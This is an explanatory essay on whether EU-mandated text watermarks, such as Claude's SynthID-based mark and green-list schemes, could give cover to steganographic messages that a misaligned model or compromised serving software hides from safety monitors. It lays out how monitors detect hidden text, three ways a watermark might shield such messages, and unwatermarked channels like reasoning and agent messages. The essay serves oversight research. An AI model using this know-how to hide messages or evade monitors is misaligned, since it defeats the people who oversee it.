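# Do mandatory watermarks in AI text hide a model's secret messages from monitors?

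## Watermarks, hidden messages and the ways one could cover for the other

A text watermark is a pattern in word choice that an AI provider adds to its model's output so that a detector with the right secret number can later identify the text as machine-made. Several large providers adopted or announced watermarks in 2026, after EU law began to require machine-readable marking of AI-generated text. AI safety researchers have meanwhile been studying hidden messages, which they worry a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could place in ordinary-looking prose to avoid detection by the people and programs that check its output. Both watermarks and hidden messages rely on choices between words that would work equally well. A compulsory watermark might therefore hide a secret message, depending largely on whether a detector can distinguish the two.

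### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A neural network takes in the prompt and the text so far and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Separate software, called the sampler, then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) defines the model as a deterministic function from text to probabilities, with randomness only in the decoding step.

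Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe the two steps in more detail. The network gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, and the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T) turns the scores into probabilities. T is the temperature, and lowering it concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token. The sampler then needs a random number, which a pseudorandom generator computes from a starting value (the seed) and the position in the text. One common sampler lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a number u on that line, and picks the token whose segment contains u. Another, the Gumbel-max trick, adds random noise to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the largest result, which still picks each token with probability pᵢ. Given the same probabilities and seed, either sampler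 should pick the same token again, though small rounding differences in real hardware can make two runs with the same seed diverge.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the sentence "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could well be "overcast" or "grey". Suppose that each word is a single token and that the network gives each exactly 50%. The sampler writes "overcast" if u falls below 0.5 and "grey" otherwise. Temperature makes no difference, since equal scores give equal probabilities at any T. The choice is equivalent to a fair coin toss, which carries one bit of information, and the reader loses next to nothing either way. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", however, only "Mathematica" fits, so there is no choice to make. Ordinary prose is full of choices like the one about the weather, while arithmetic and exact code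 have far fewer.

### Watermarks and steganography

According to Anthropic, Claude's watermark changes only where u comes from. The software computes it from a secret number, the key, and the few words that come before. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes this as swapping one source of pseudorandomness for an otherwise identical private one. If the key and the words "today was cold and" yield 0.31, the sampler writes "overcast". After other words the number might be 0.74, and the sampler would write "grey". Over many different contexts, each word still comes up half the time.

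Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation at every such point and check whether the word on the page is the one the key selects. In a text with twenty fifty-fifty choices, unmarked writing would match the key on all twenty about once in a million times (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), while marked writing would always match. Actual detectors have to use a score, because real probabilities are seldom equal and people edit what they paste. Anthropic warns that short passages provide too little evidence. Other watermarks leave the random number unchanged and adjust the probabilities, so that 50–50 becomes, say, 60–40 in favour of a word the key selects.

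Steganography means hiding a message in ordinary-looking text so that its existence goes unnoticed. In the standard example, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described in 1984, two prisoners plan an escape through letters that the warden reads. Steganalysis is the warden's task of detecting that a text carries a hidden message, whether or not anyone can read it. In AI oversight, the warden's role belongs to the monitor, which is a person, program or model that checks an AI system's output for signs of misbehaviour. Classical steganalysis compares the suspect text with a cover distribution, the statistics of innocent text, and flags the text when the two differ by enough.

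Concern about models hiding messages is recent, and their skill so far appears limited. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) describe early signs that models can reason in simple codes when instructed to, though they do worse as the task grows more complex. The recipient of a hidden message may be another model, or the same model a little later if the message sits in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer and that monitors now rely on. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) found that most methods that hide messages by generating text can be adapted to large language models, but most methods for detecting hidden messages (steganalysis) have not yet been.

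A good deal of the technical literature classes text watermarks as steganography, as does the blogger John Gruber, who called Anthropic's technique "a form of steganography" in his August 2026 Daring Fireball essay, *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) calls text watermarking a special case of linguistic steganography because the watermark is a message hidden in a passage of text, and *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) uses the same definition. Gleichauf and Geer (2024), writing from a cybersecurity perspective in *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, also call watermarks steganography, but their reason fits Claude's case less well. They hold that steganography depends on a secret algorithm, whereas Google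 DeepMind published the method that Claude's watermark follows, and only the key is secret.

One argument against calling a watermark steganography is that steganography hides the existence of a message, while the provider has told everyone, including monitors, that the watermark is there. A watermark also goes into all of a model's text and usually carries a single bit about the text's origin (marked or unmarked), whereas a hidden message can be about anything and appears only where its sender chooses to put it.

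Researchers distinguish steganography from watermarking in different ways. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) say the main difference is that steganography lets the recipient decode a message, while a watermark permits only a yes-or-no check. They also set no requirement for steganographic schemes on false positives, meaning texts that seem to contain a message but don't. Fairoze and colleagues say the goal of steganography is undetectability, while the goal of watermarking is to preserve the quality of the text. This distinction is hard to maintain, because their formal condition for unchanged quality is that no efficient test can tell marked from unmarked text without the key, which is itself a form of undetectability. Lin and colleagues explicitly make undetectability a core requirement of watermarks.

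Rinberg and colleagues place watermarks and steganography on a spectrum, with steganography as something like a watermark repeated until it conveys more than one bit. They say that even the highest-capacity robust watermarks convey about one bit per block of text, and that each block needs roughly 128 bits of randomness, or 128 choices like the one between "overcast" and "grey". Steganography that doesn't have to survive editing can use nearly all of those bits.

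Most of the literature supports Gruber's usage. The objection still identifies what matters for oversight, which is that someone accountable has declared the mark and can produce its key. It is therefore convenient to use "watermark" for the provider's declared pattern and "steganography" for a message whose sender wants it to go unnoticed. The declared pattern is also hidden in one respect, because even if everyone knows that a provider marks its text, only someone with the key, or with access to a detector that uses it, can find the mark in a given paragraph.

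### Who sends and who watches

Either the model itself or compromised serving software could put a hidden message into the model's output. The model's network shapes the probabilities of words, so it could turn an even choice between "overcast" and "grey" into 90–10. But the model does not control the sampler, which picks the word, so if the probabilities stay at 50–50, it cannot determine which word appears. Whoever controls the serving software, the programs that run the model and return its answers, also controls the sampler. They could make it pick "overcast" every time without changing the network's probabilities.

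Rinberg and colleagues study a compromised server, where an attacker tries to smuggle out the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, inside ordinary replies. They propose inference verification as a defence, which means rerunning the model on the recorded input to check that it would have produced the recorded output. They note in a footnote that this gives no protection when a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. The same reasoning applies to any message that originates in the network, because an honest rerun computes the same skewed probabilities and so finds no discrepancy. A misaligned model that broke into its own serving software would be acting as a compromised server, and would then be subject to inference verification.

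The sampler adds the watermark. In normal operation the model has no access to the key or the random numbers, so it can't predict a marked draw any better than an unmarked one. Compromised serving software is much better placed to use the watermark as cover, because the key has to be available wherever the marking happens.

Monitors differ as well, chiefly in what they hold. Take a monitor that comes upon the word "overcast" in a reply:

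- With the text alone, it can compare the reply with what such text usually looks like. It does not know that "grey" was equally likely.
- With the text and the model, it can rerun the network, provided it also has the prompt, and learn that "overcast" had a probability of 50%. The word was a fair candidate. Why the sampler chose it over "grey" stays unknown.
- With the text, the model and the key, it can also recompute u and find out which of the two words the sampler should have written. If u was 0.74 and the reply has "overcast", something other than the watermark chose the word, unless a rounding difference tipped the balance.

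Outside researchers who study a commercial model generally have just its text to examine. Only the provider, or someone it trusts with both the model and the key, can run the full check.

### Three ways a watermark might give cover

The worry that watermarks shelter secret messages runs together three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

According to the raised-baseline claim, the watermark makes all of a model's text look abnormal, which makes real signals hard to detect. Every steganalysis detector has a false alarm rate, the share of innocent texts that it flags. If watermarking makes innocent texts look more suspicious, the operator must either accept more false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more hidden messages. The claim depends on whether the watermark changes any statistic that the monitor can see. Gruber assumes that a watermark makes the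 model pick worse words than it otherwise would. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, answered that a user cannot tell pseudorandom choices from truly random ones. Aaronson is not neutral, since he proposed the family of methods to which Claude's watermark belongs, but the two-word example supports him for a single text, because the odds are even with or without the watermark.

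Lin and colleagues note that many watermarking methods that leave a single response undistorted can produce noticeable distortions when someone queries the model repeatedly. For example, if the key and the preceding words fix u completely, a thousand replies containing "today was cold and" will all continue with "overcast", where an ordinary sampler would have written it about five hundred times. But monitors may never have had a reliable baseline for a watermark to distort. Anwar and colleagues argue that nobody can build a trustworthy cover distribution for a model's written reasoning, because collecting innocent samples requires already knowing which samples are innocent, and because normal reasoning varies a great deal from one model to another.

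The excuse claim concerns people more than statistics. If a detector flags a reply, a developer under pressure to ship might attribute the odd pattern to the watermark. Gruber complained that a secret key "calls every single word choice into question". He was talking about the quality of the prose, but the same doubt could be used to dismiss an alarm. Such alarms are already ambiguous. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a strange passage of reasoning from OpenAI's model o3 and leave open whether it is encoded or merely odd. They also point out that quirks of training can make innocent text look anomalous. A watermark would add another innocent explanation, but one that the holder of the key can check, unlike a quirk of training. How well the excuse works therefore depends on who has access to the key and whether anyone requires them to use it.

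The carrier claim is that the watermark's own machinery conveys the secret message. The claim has some basis, since Lin and colleagues observe that many existing watermarking schemes rest, explicitly or implicitly, on steganography. Some watermarks can also carry more than one bit. In their tests, Fairoze and colleagues embedded a digital signature, encoded in 328 or 360 bits, in roughly one to two thousand tokens. Anthropic states that Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation, but this describes the system as designed, and altered software might use the watermark differently. A model without the key has no obvious way to exploit the machinery. Compromised software does, but whoever controls the sampler could send messages without a watermark. Compared with the same software without a watermark, the watermark may add little more than a plausible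 reason for the sampler to use a secret key.

No published study appears to have tested these possibilities directly, by giving a watermarked model a message to hide and measuring how well detectors separate the message from the watermark. Legal and company documents show which text is watermarked and who can check it, which matters mostly for whether a watermark could serve as an excuse for suspicious text. Mathematical results show how much each watermark design disturbs the text, and when any test could tell a watermark from a hidden message. The experiments fall into three groups: detectors that have only the text, inference verification with the sampling key, and measurements of what Anwar and colleagues call the steganographic gap, which is how much more a text helps a reader who knows the code than an equally able reader who doesn't. Measuring this gap doesn't require knowing the distribution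 of text without hidden messages, so a watermark that raised the baseline would interfere with it less.

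## Legal and company documents: which text is marked and who can check it

EU law requires AI providers to mark what their systems generate, but it does not require the mark to be a secret pattern in the words. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way and to make it detectable as AI-generated or AI-altered. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on the article that a mark is machine-readable if software can easily recognise and extract it without human help. The Act's preamble lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, logging and fingerprinting as examples of suitable techniques. Most of these leave the words of a text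 unchanged.

The article also requires providers to make detection possible by giving people who may come across the content a way to check it. The Commission does not accept a mark without a means of checking. Both duties are meant to help people tell AI-generated content from other content. The expected beneficiaries listed in the guidelines include regulators, independent researchers, news media and online platforms. The stated aims do not include helping developers oversee their own models.

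The article took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that providers do not have to go back and mark older output. An archive from the autumn of 2026 may therefore hold both marked and unmarked text, which makes it harder to use as a baseline. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

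### How the mark became a watermark

The requirement for a hidden pattern comes from the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. Providers who sign the Code must normally add both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF. Free-form text, such as a chat reply, has no file to hold metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone, and requires one when the text is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words.

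The drafters judged that current techniques reach basic reliability at 200 tokens, and they expect the threshold to fall. Shorter replies will often contain the watermark anyway, because a sampler that marks text during generation must start before the reply's length is known.

According to the legal news service Mondaq, an earlier draft of the Code let providers use fingerprinting or logging where neither metadata nor watermarks were reliable, and gave text as an example. With logging, the provider keeps a copy of what its system wrote and checks suspect passages against it. Logging doesn't affect the system's choice of words, so it would hardly have raised the question of whether marking text hides secret messages. In the final Code, logging and fingerprinting are optional and do not suffice on their own.

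Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed it as adequate, so signatories can use it to show that they comply with the law. Supervisors will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, although the drafters added that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other adequate means. The Commission suggests that it compare its own measures with the Code's, and warns that it may face more requests for information.

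Signatories may also switch to another technique if they can prove to the authorities that it performs at least as well. The law requires a mark, and a watermark is the method regulators have approved in advance for plain text, so it is slightly inaccurate to call text watermarks mandatory.

The approved route leaves open two design choices that bear on hidden messages. The European Commission's Code defines a watermark as a marker that people cannot perceive and that survives alteration of the content. A pattern that any software could read would meet that definition, so each provider decides whether to keep the key secret. The Code also does not limit a watermark to a single bit, but if a watermark carries additional information, signatories must include it in the detection results. The size of the payload is therefore no legal obstacle to what the carrier claim describes, a secret message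 carried by the watermark's own machinery. An official detector should, however, at least reveal whatever information the provider has openly put in the watermark.

### Reasoning, code and messages between agents

Much of the text that matters to AI safety monitors falls outside the marking duty. The European Commission's guidelines apply Article 50(2) to AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) only when an action produces content that people perceive. The guidelines exempt intermediate steps "such as reasoning and chain of thought", web requests and browser actions that nobody is meant to perceive directly, and agent-to-agent messages that software processes automatically and no person sees. They also exempt source code and the comments integral to it.

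These exemptions follow from the article's purpose, since text that the public never sees cannot mislead the public. But a misaligned model might use these same exempt channels to pass a hidden message to another model or to itself. If providers mark only what the law requires, these channels will contain no watermark that could hide such a message. A monitor could treat a reasoning trace as unwatermarked text, and a developer could not attribute an odd pattern in it to a watermark.

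A narrower exemption might cover AI companies' internal use of their own models. It applies to strictly technical business output, such as internal documentation, if only a limited, pre-defined group of professionals sees it and safeguards keep it inside the organisation. A report that a research agent writes for its developer's engineers could qualify, though the guidelines do not mention that case. The output must meet every condition, so a company could not declare all its internal text exempt.

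It is unclear whether the exemption for agents' messages covers messages that a human monitor reads. The exemption holds only as long as people do not perceive the messages, and a monitor who reads the logs does perceive them. Taken literally, this means human oversight would bring back the duty to mark. The Commission probably did not intend this, because the same passage makes the exemption depend on where the provider intends the output to go. But the Commission does not discuss monitors, or the reasoning that a chat product displays to its users, which people also perceive.

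These exclusions also have limited legal weight. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (20 July 2026), the European Commission approved the substance of the guidelines but put off formal adoption until every language version was ready. The guidelines apply only once adopted. Even then, they are the Commission's interpretation, which it expects to revise in light of practice and rulings by the EU's Court of Justice.

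### What Claude's watermark covers

Anthropic signed the Code and marks more text than the Commission's reading requires. Its watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Anthropic applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says users cannot turn it off. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark covers text from Anthropic's own apps, its coding tool and its developer API, and from Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

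| Kind of text | Duty to mark, as the European Commission reads it | Watermark in Claude's output, as Anthropic describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Long chat reply | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | No, treated as a minor alteration | Yes, because Claude chooses every word |
| Source code | No | Sparse, mainly in comments and arbitrary names |
| Written reasoning | No | Not stated |
| Web requests and other tool calls | No, if people are not meant to perceive them directly | Not stated |
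| Messages between agents | No, if no person sees them | Not stated |

The last three rows matter most for hidden messages, but Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether the text they cover is marked. Anthropic promises watermarks on "all generated text by supported models" and says the marking happens at the model level, whichever product the text comes from. Technically, generated text includes reasoning and tool calls. However, Anthropic also warns that some platforms or features may not support certain kinds of mark, and its explanations are about text that people read and copy. Marking every token would probably be simpler to build, but that is a guess about the engineering, not a statement from Anthropic.

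How a monitor should work depends on whether Claude's reasoning carries the watermark. If it does, anyone building a detector for hidden messages in reasoning needs marked samples to calibrate it, and ideally the key. If it doesn't, the problem is confined to final replies. The question is less pressing for code, where the model has few free choices between words, because this weakens the watermark and also limits any hidden message that depends on those choices.

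The watermark can also be missing for innocent reasons. On six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, it may be unreliable when a developer changes the temperature, or changes top-k or top-p, which restrict the sampler to the most likely tokens. On any model, short passages, heavy editing and paraphrase can prevent detection. A missing watermark could still alert a monitor to serving software that ignored the key and chose words for its own purposes, since this would tend to erase the pattern. But the innocent causes make that alert less reliable, so the monitor would first have to know the model, its settings and whether anyone had edited the text.

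A detected mark is also limited evidence. Anthropic describes a positive result as a sign that Claude may have processed the content, which includes proofreading or summarising someone else's work. The result concerns the origin of the passage as a whole, so it does not show that the watermark explains every unusual word choice.

### Google, OpenAI and the other signatories

Google owns the original method and has used it on text for longer. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) announced the company's signature on 24 July and cited SynthID, its family of watermarks for several kinds of media. While the toolkit was still in beta, Google DeepMind wrote that it had extended SynthID to text from the Gemini app and its web version. It is unclear from that statement whether text from the Gemini API is also marked. This matters to companies that build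 products on Gemini, because the law treats them as providers too and lets them rely on a compliant mark applied by the model's developer.

OpenAI also signed, but its public documents describe marks for other media. In September 2026, OpenAI's customer guidance, *EU AI Act*, listed signed metadata and SynthID watermarks for images and audio, but no watermark for text. The newsletter God of Prompt had reported in August that OpenAI aimed to extend its provenance signals to text and had not publicly deployed a text watermark in ChatGPT. A newsletter is weak evidence, though OpenAI's own list is consistent with the report. In its statement of support for the Code, OpenAI promised to comply with the requirements that apply to its "relevant products", but did not specify there which products those were. The deadline for older systems has since passed, so OpenAI may have added a text watermark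 or chosen another solution it is prepared to defend.

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code for providers, according to the European Commission. Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere are among them. The list of signatories does not describe whether or how each company marks its text. xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list, but Article 50(2) still applies to them if they offer their systems in the EU.

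Different companies use different keys. Anthropic notes that its key cannot identify text from another company's model, even if that model also uses a watermark. A monitor that oversees agents from several providers would therefore need access to several detectors. Text that one model wrote and another revised might also contain traces of two watermarks.

Rules outside Europe put less pressure on providers to watermark the wording of text. California's AI Transparency Act, as enacted in 2024, requires hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover text and require visible labels in certain cases and an implicit label in a file's metadata, but they only encourage digital watermarks. Watermarks in word choice therefore result mainly from the European rules, though users elsewhere also receive them when a provider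 such as Anthropic marks its text everywhere.

### Who can use the detectors

Under the European Commission's Code, anyone who may see AI-generated content should be able to check it, in most cases free of charge. Free-form text is an exception because its watermarks are less reliable, so signatories may restrict its detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need. The Code's examples are regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, "trusted flaggers" (bodies with a recognised role in reporting illegal content online), independent researchers, educational and research organisations, and civil society groups. The restriction should last only until better detectors become the state of the art.

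Anthropic has used the exception. Its text detector is in private preview for these kinds of organisation, and for selected businesses that must check marks on their own Claude output to comply with the Act. Anthropic plans to widen access. A safety team at a company that uses Claude might get the detector because the company has a legal duty to mark content, but not because the team wants to look for misbehaviour.

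Outside researchers are in a better position because the Code entitles them to use the detectors free and without a cap on the number of requests, subject to access controls. They could collect Claude's replies, confirm which ones carry the mark, and measure whether a detector for hidden messages raises more false alarms on the marked ones. This would directly test the raised-baseline claim if they could also obtain comparable unmarked text. Such text may be hard to get from current versions of Claude without Anthropic's help, because the company has added watermarks to so many of its models.

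Signatories must indicate, where feasible, whether a detection result rests on metadata, a watermark or something else. On request, they must supply the result in a digitally signed form with a timestamp and a fingerprint of the submitted text. They may also state how much of the text their system generated, or which parts. A signed result would give a monitor lasting proof that a reply carried the provider's mark on a given date. It would be less useful for rebutting the excuse that the watermark caused a suspicious pattern, because that excuse concerns particular words and most results concern the passage as a whole.

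The Code sets no maximum error rate. Signatories must demonstrate low error rates on varied samples, including text of different lengths and text from other sources, but they test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A monitor that uses an official detector therefore has to ask the provider how often the detector flags unmarked text.

### Who holds the key

A provider can let others use a detector without giving them the key, by running the detector on its own server and returning only the result for each passage. The Code's explicit rule on confidential keys covers only the private keys that sign metadata. For watermarks, the Code sets only a general duty to protect access to a detector where uncontrolled access could compromise the marking technique. It also accepts a public specification from which anyone could build a detector. The European Commission's guidelines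 lean further towards openness, because they let a provider rely on its own detector only until there are standard ones, which would ideally run on the user's device.

A watermark like Claude's uses the same key to write the pattern and to detect it, so a detector that anyone could run on a laptop would have to contain the key in some form. Publishing the key would let any monitor with the model and the prompt check individual word choices. It would also make the mark easy to forge, and a model could then obtain the key to its own watermark. Schemes like the one Fairoze and colleagues built, which sign text with a private key and verify it with a public one, would let anyone detect the mark while the private key stays secret.

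The next deadline will push providers to choose an arrangement. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that a person with a suspect text does not have to try every company's tool in turn. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final Code, sets out four ways to do it:

- a standard access method that passes each query to the right company's detector
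- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use
- a shared detector that a group of signatories runs and others can join
- another solution that achieves a comparable result.

The standard access method and the shared detector can both keep the keys on servers, but anyone could read a signpost without a key. A signpost would tell an outside monitor which provider's watermark to expect in a passage. In plain text, though, a detector of hidden messages would have to allow for the signpost as one more pattern. Freshfields notes that the second draft required a publicly readable watermark for images, audio and video, and that the final Code made it one of several options.

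None of these arrangements deals with covert messages, and the Code's provisions for AI providers never mention them. Under the Code, signatories are meant to test against copying, removal, regeneration and modification of the mark, which all concern people who want to disguise where a text came from. A reply that carried both an intact watermark and a secret message would pass every such test. The Code also doesn't give safety monitors, inside or outside the company, any right to the watermark key.

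Market surveillance authorities come closest to having access to the watermark key. A signatory must give them access to its marking and detection solutions when they make a reasoned request. If it stops offering a detector without replacing it, it must give them that detector under confidentiality safeguards. For Claude and other systems whose provider also built the underlying model, the competent authority is the Commission's AI Office. It is not specified whether access to a "solution" includes the key, and the authority's task is in any case to check compliance with the transparency rules.

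The documents do not prevent a provider's safety team from using the key, but they do not require the provider to let it. A full check also needs the original prompt, and the European Commission's Code expressly creates no general commitment to log or retain prompts. To rule out the watermark as an explanation for a suspicious reply, a company would have to keep prompts voluntarily and arrange in advance for its monitoring team to have access to both the prompts and the key.

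## Mathematics of watermarks: how much each design changes the text

Watermark designs differ widely in how much a monitor without the key could notice. Green lists, a standard baseline in research, shift the probabilities of words. The keyed sampling that Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022 keeps the probabilities the same and replaces only the random draw that picks each word. Google DeepMind's tournament method, which Gemini's and Claude's watermarks are based on, keeps some of the ordinary randomness. Cryptographers have also designed watermarks that no efficient test can find without the key, but these need more text for detection and survive editing less well. To illustrate all of these designs, suppose a model is completing the sentence "The weather today was cold and…" and gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% probability each.

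### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark that favours a different random subset of the vocabulary at every step. A hash function turns the preceding token and the key into a number, which seeds a random generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The software then adds a constant δ to the network's raw score for every green token and converts the scores to probabilities as usual.

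Suppose γ is one half, δ is 2, and the split after "and" puts "overcast" on the green list and "grey" on the red. The two raw scores were equal, so the odds become e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, and "overcast" rises from 50% to 88%. If both words land on the same list, the odds stay even. The rule has little effect after "Principia". If "Mathematica" starts at 99.9% and lands on the red list, its probability falls only to about 99.3%. A stricter version of the method bans red tokens outright, which would sometimes rule out the only sensible word, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

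The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position, counts the green tokens G among T tokens, and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

This z measures how many standard deviations the green count lies above the average for unmarked text. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, compared with an average of about 100 in unmarked text, then z = 40/√50 ≈ 5.7. Chance would produce such a count in roughly one in a hundred million unmarked texts. The example is realistic, since 200 watermarked choices between two equally likely words would yield about 138 green tokens on average. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, which requires about 128 green tokens in 200 and gives a false alarm rate of 3 in 100,000. In their test on 200-token passages from a small open model, the average count was 159.5, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. Those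 it missed were mostly passages with few free choices, such as text the model had memorised.

When the network gives "overcast" and "grey" even odds, "overcast" still comes up half the time on average over all possible keys, because the two words are green equally often. The method's main drawback appears when the odds are uneven. Suppose the network instead gives "overcast" 80% and "grey" 20%. If only "overcast" is on the green list, its probability rises to 97%. If only "grey" is on the list, the probability of "overcast" falls to 35%. The average over all keys, including those that put both words on the same list, is 73%. Whatever the key, a green list therefore makes second-best words more common overall than the model alone would make them. Someone who has the model and enough marked text could measure that shift without knowing which words are green.

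Because the split depends only on the preceding token, the watermark favours the same half of the vocabulary after every "and". *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* reports that hashing the preceding tokens visibly distorts text in practice, for example by repeating certain tokens excessively, and that the distortion is clear with prompts like "Give me a list of 20 movies".

### Aaronson's keyed sampling

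In his November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson proposed leaving the model's probabilities unchanged and choosing each token pseudorandomly with a key that only the provider knows. When several tokens are equally likely, the software uses the key to score each one and picks the highest. Otherwise it uses the Gumbel-max trick, with noise generated from the key and the few preceding tokens.

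In the weather sentence, the key might give "overcast" the number 0.31 and "grey" 0.74. The sampler then writes "grey", and will do so whenever the preceding words and the probabilities are the same. With another key the numbers might be 0.90 and 0.22, so the sampler would write "overcast". Over many keys, each word is chosen half the time, and a word with a probability of 80% is chosen under 80% of keys. Aaronson later described this in *Theory and AI Alignment* as changing only how the sampler uses the model's probabilities, which is why the quality of the text does not suffer.

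To detect the mark, the key holder recomputes the number u for each token and adds up −ln(1−u). In unmarked text, u is unrelated to the writer's choices, so the score averages 1 per token. In marked text, when two words are equally likely, the method picks the one with the larger u, which raises the average to 1.5. Over 200 such choices the total is about 300 instead of 200, an excess of 7.1 standard deviations. The green list with δ = 2 would average an excess of about 5.4 standard deviations on the same choices. Aaronson's method gives stronger evidence while leaving the average probabilities exactly as they were. All of the evidence is in the match between the words and the key, which a reader without the key cannot compute.

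That reader can't notice anything unusual in a single reply, provided no stretch of preceding tokens occurs twice, but may notice a pattern across several replies. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, point out that if someone sends the same prompt repeatedly, the first token of every reply will be identical. In the extreme case, the whole reply will be identical, so a user who presses "regenerate" will get the same text again.

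### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, described the Google DeepMind method. Aaronson calls it extremely similar to his own, but it leaves part of each choice to ordinary chance. It works in four steps:

1. The software hashes the last four tokens with the key to get a seed.
2. From the seed it gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, with a fresh set of scores for each round.
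3. It draws candidates at random from the model's own probabilities, so that a likely word may enter several times.
4. It pairs the candidates off. In each pair the higher score wins, with ties broken at random, and the winners go on to the next round until one is left.

In a single round with two candidates, where "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "grey" wins only if both candidates are "grey". That happens a quarter of the time, so the probability of "overcast" rises from 50% to 75%. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) gives the general rule for one round. A token with probability p and score g ends up with probability p(1 + g − ḡ), where ḡ is the average score of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. For "overcast", this gives 0.5 × (1 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

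The rule also shows why the tournament passes the test that the green list fails. If "overcast" starts at 80%, it rises to 96% when it alone scores 1 and falls to 64% when "grey" alone does, so the average is still 80%. The average stays the same only with two candidates per match. With three, a word that starts at 80% would average 75% over the cases in which the two scores differ. The mark would be stronger, though, as a favoured "overcast" would rise from 50% to 87.5%, about as much as under the green list. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for providers who want that strength and will accept some loss of quality. Gemini uses two candidates per match.

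More rounds make the mark easier to detect, but each adds less than the one before. The first round gives the winner of an even two-word choice a favourable score 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% in unmarked text. It also uses up some of the randomness, leaving less for later rounds. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this decline affects all existing distortion-free watermarks that stack layers in this way, and proposes weaker layers so that later ones still carry a signal.

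Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. Drawing the billion candidates for such a tournament would be impractical, but the software can calculate the final probabilities directly by applying the one-round rule 30 times. After 30 rounds, most keys turn an even choice into a nearly certain one. Two replies that reach "today was cold and" with the same key would agree on the next word more than nine times out of ten. A little randomness remains, but over many replies a 30-round tournament behaves much more like Aaronson's method than a single round does.

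Anthropic describes Claude's watermark as a method in which the key supplies the random number behind each choice of token, but leaves out the tournament. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives an outline closer to the published method, in which the key determines a score for each candidate token and sampling is biased towards high scores.

### What happens when the same words come round again

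The four-token window can cause text to loop within a single reply. If the phrase "today was cold and" occurs three times, the seed and the scores are the same each time, so the watermark keeps favoring the same next word. SynthID-Text avoids this with repeated context masking. It keeps a list of the windows it has already used for marking, and when one comes up again, it samples the next token normally, without the watermark.

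The designer chooses how many replies the list covers, a setting called K. With K = 1, the software clears the list after each reply. With K = 1,000, it checks the windows used in the last thousand replies. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem that masking over K replies makes any K consecutive replies jointly distortion-free, as long as the sampling method is distortion-free for each token.

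Suppose a thousand replies each contain "today was cold and" once. With K = 1, every reply uses the same scores to choose the next word. If those scores favour "overcast", the word would appear in about 750 of the replies with a single-round tournament, and usually in nearly all of them with a 30-round tournament. With K = 1,000, only the first reply's choice is watermarked. In the other 999, the word is chosen with even odds, so "overcast" appears about 500 times, as it would without a watermark.

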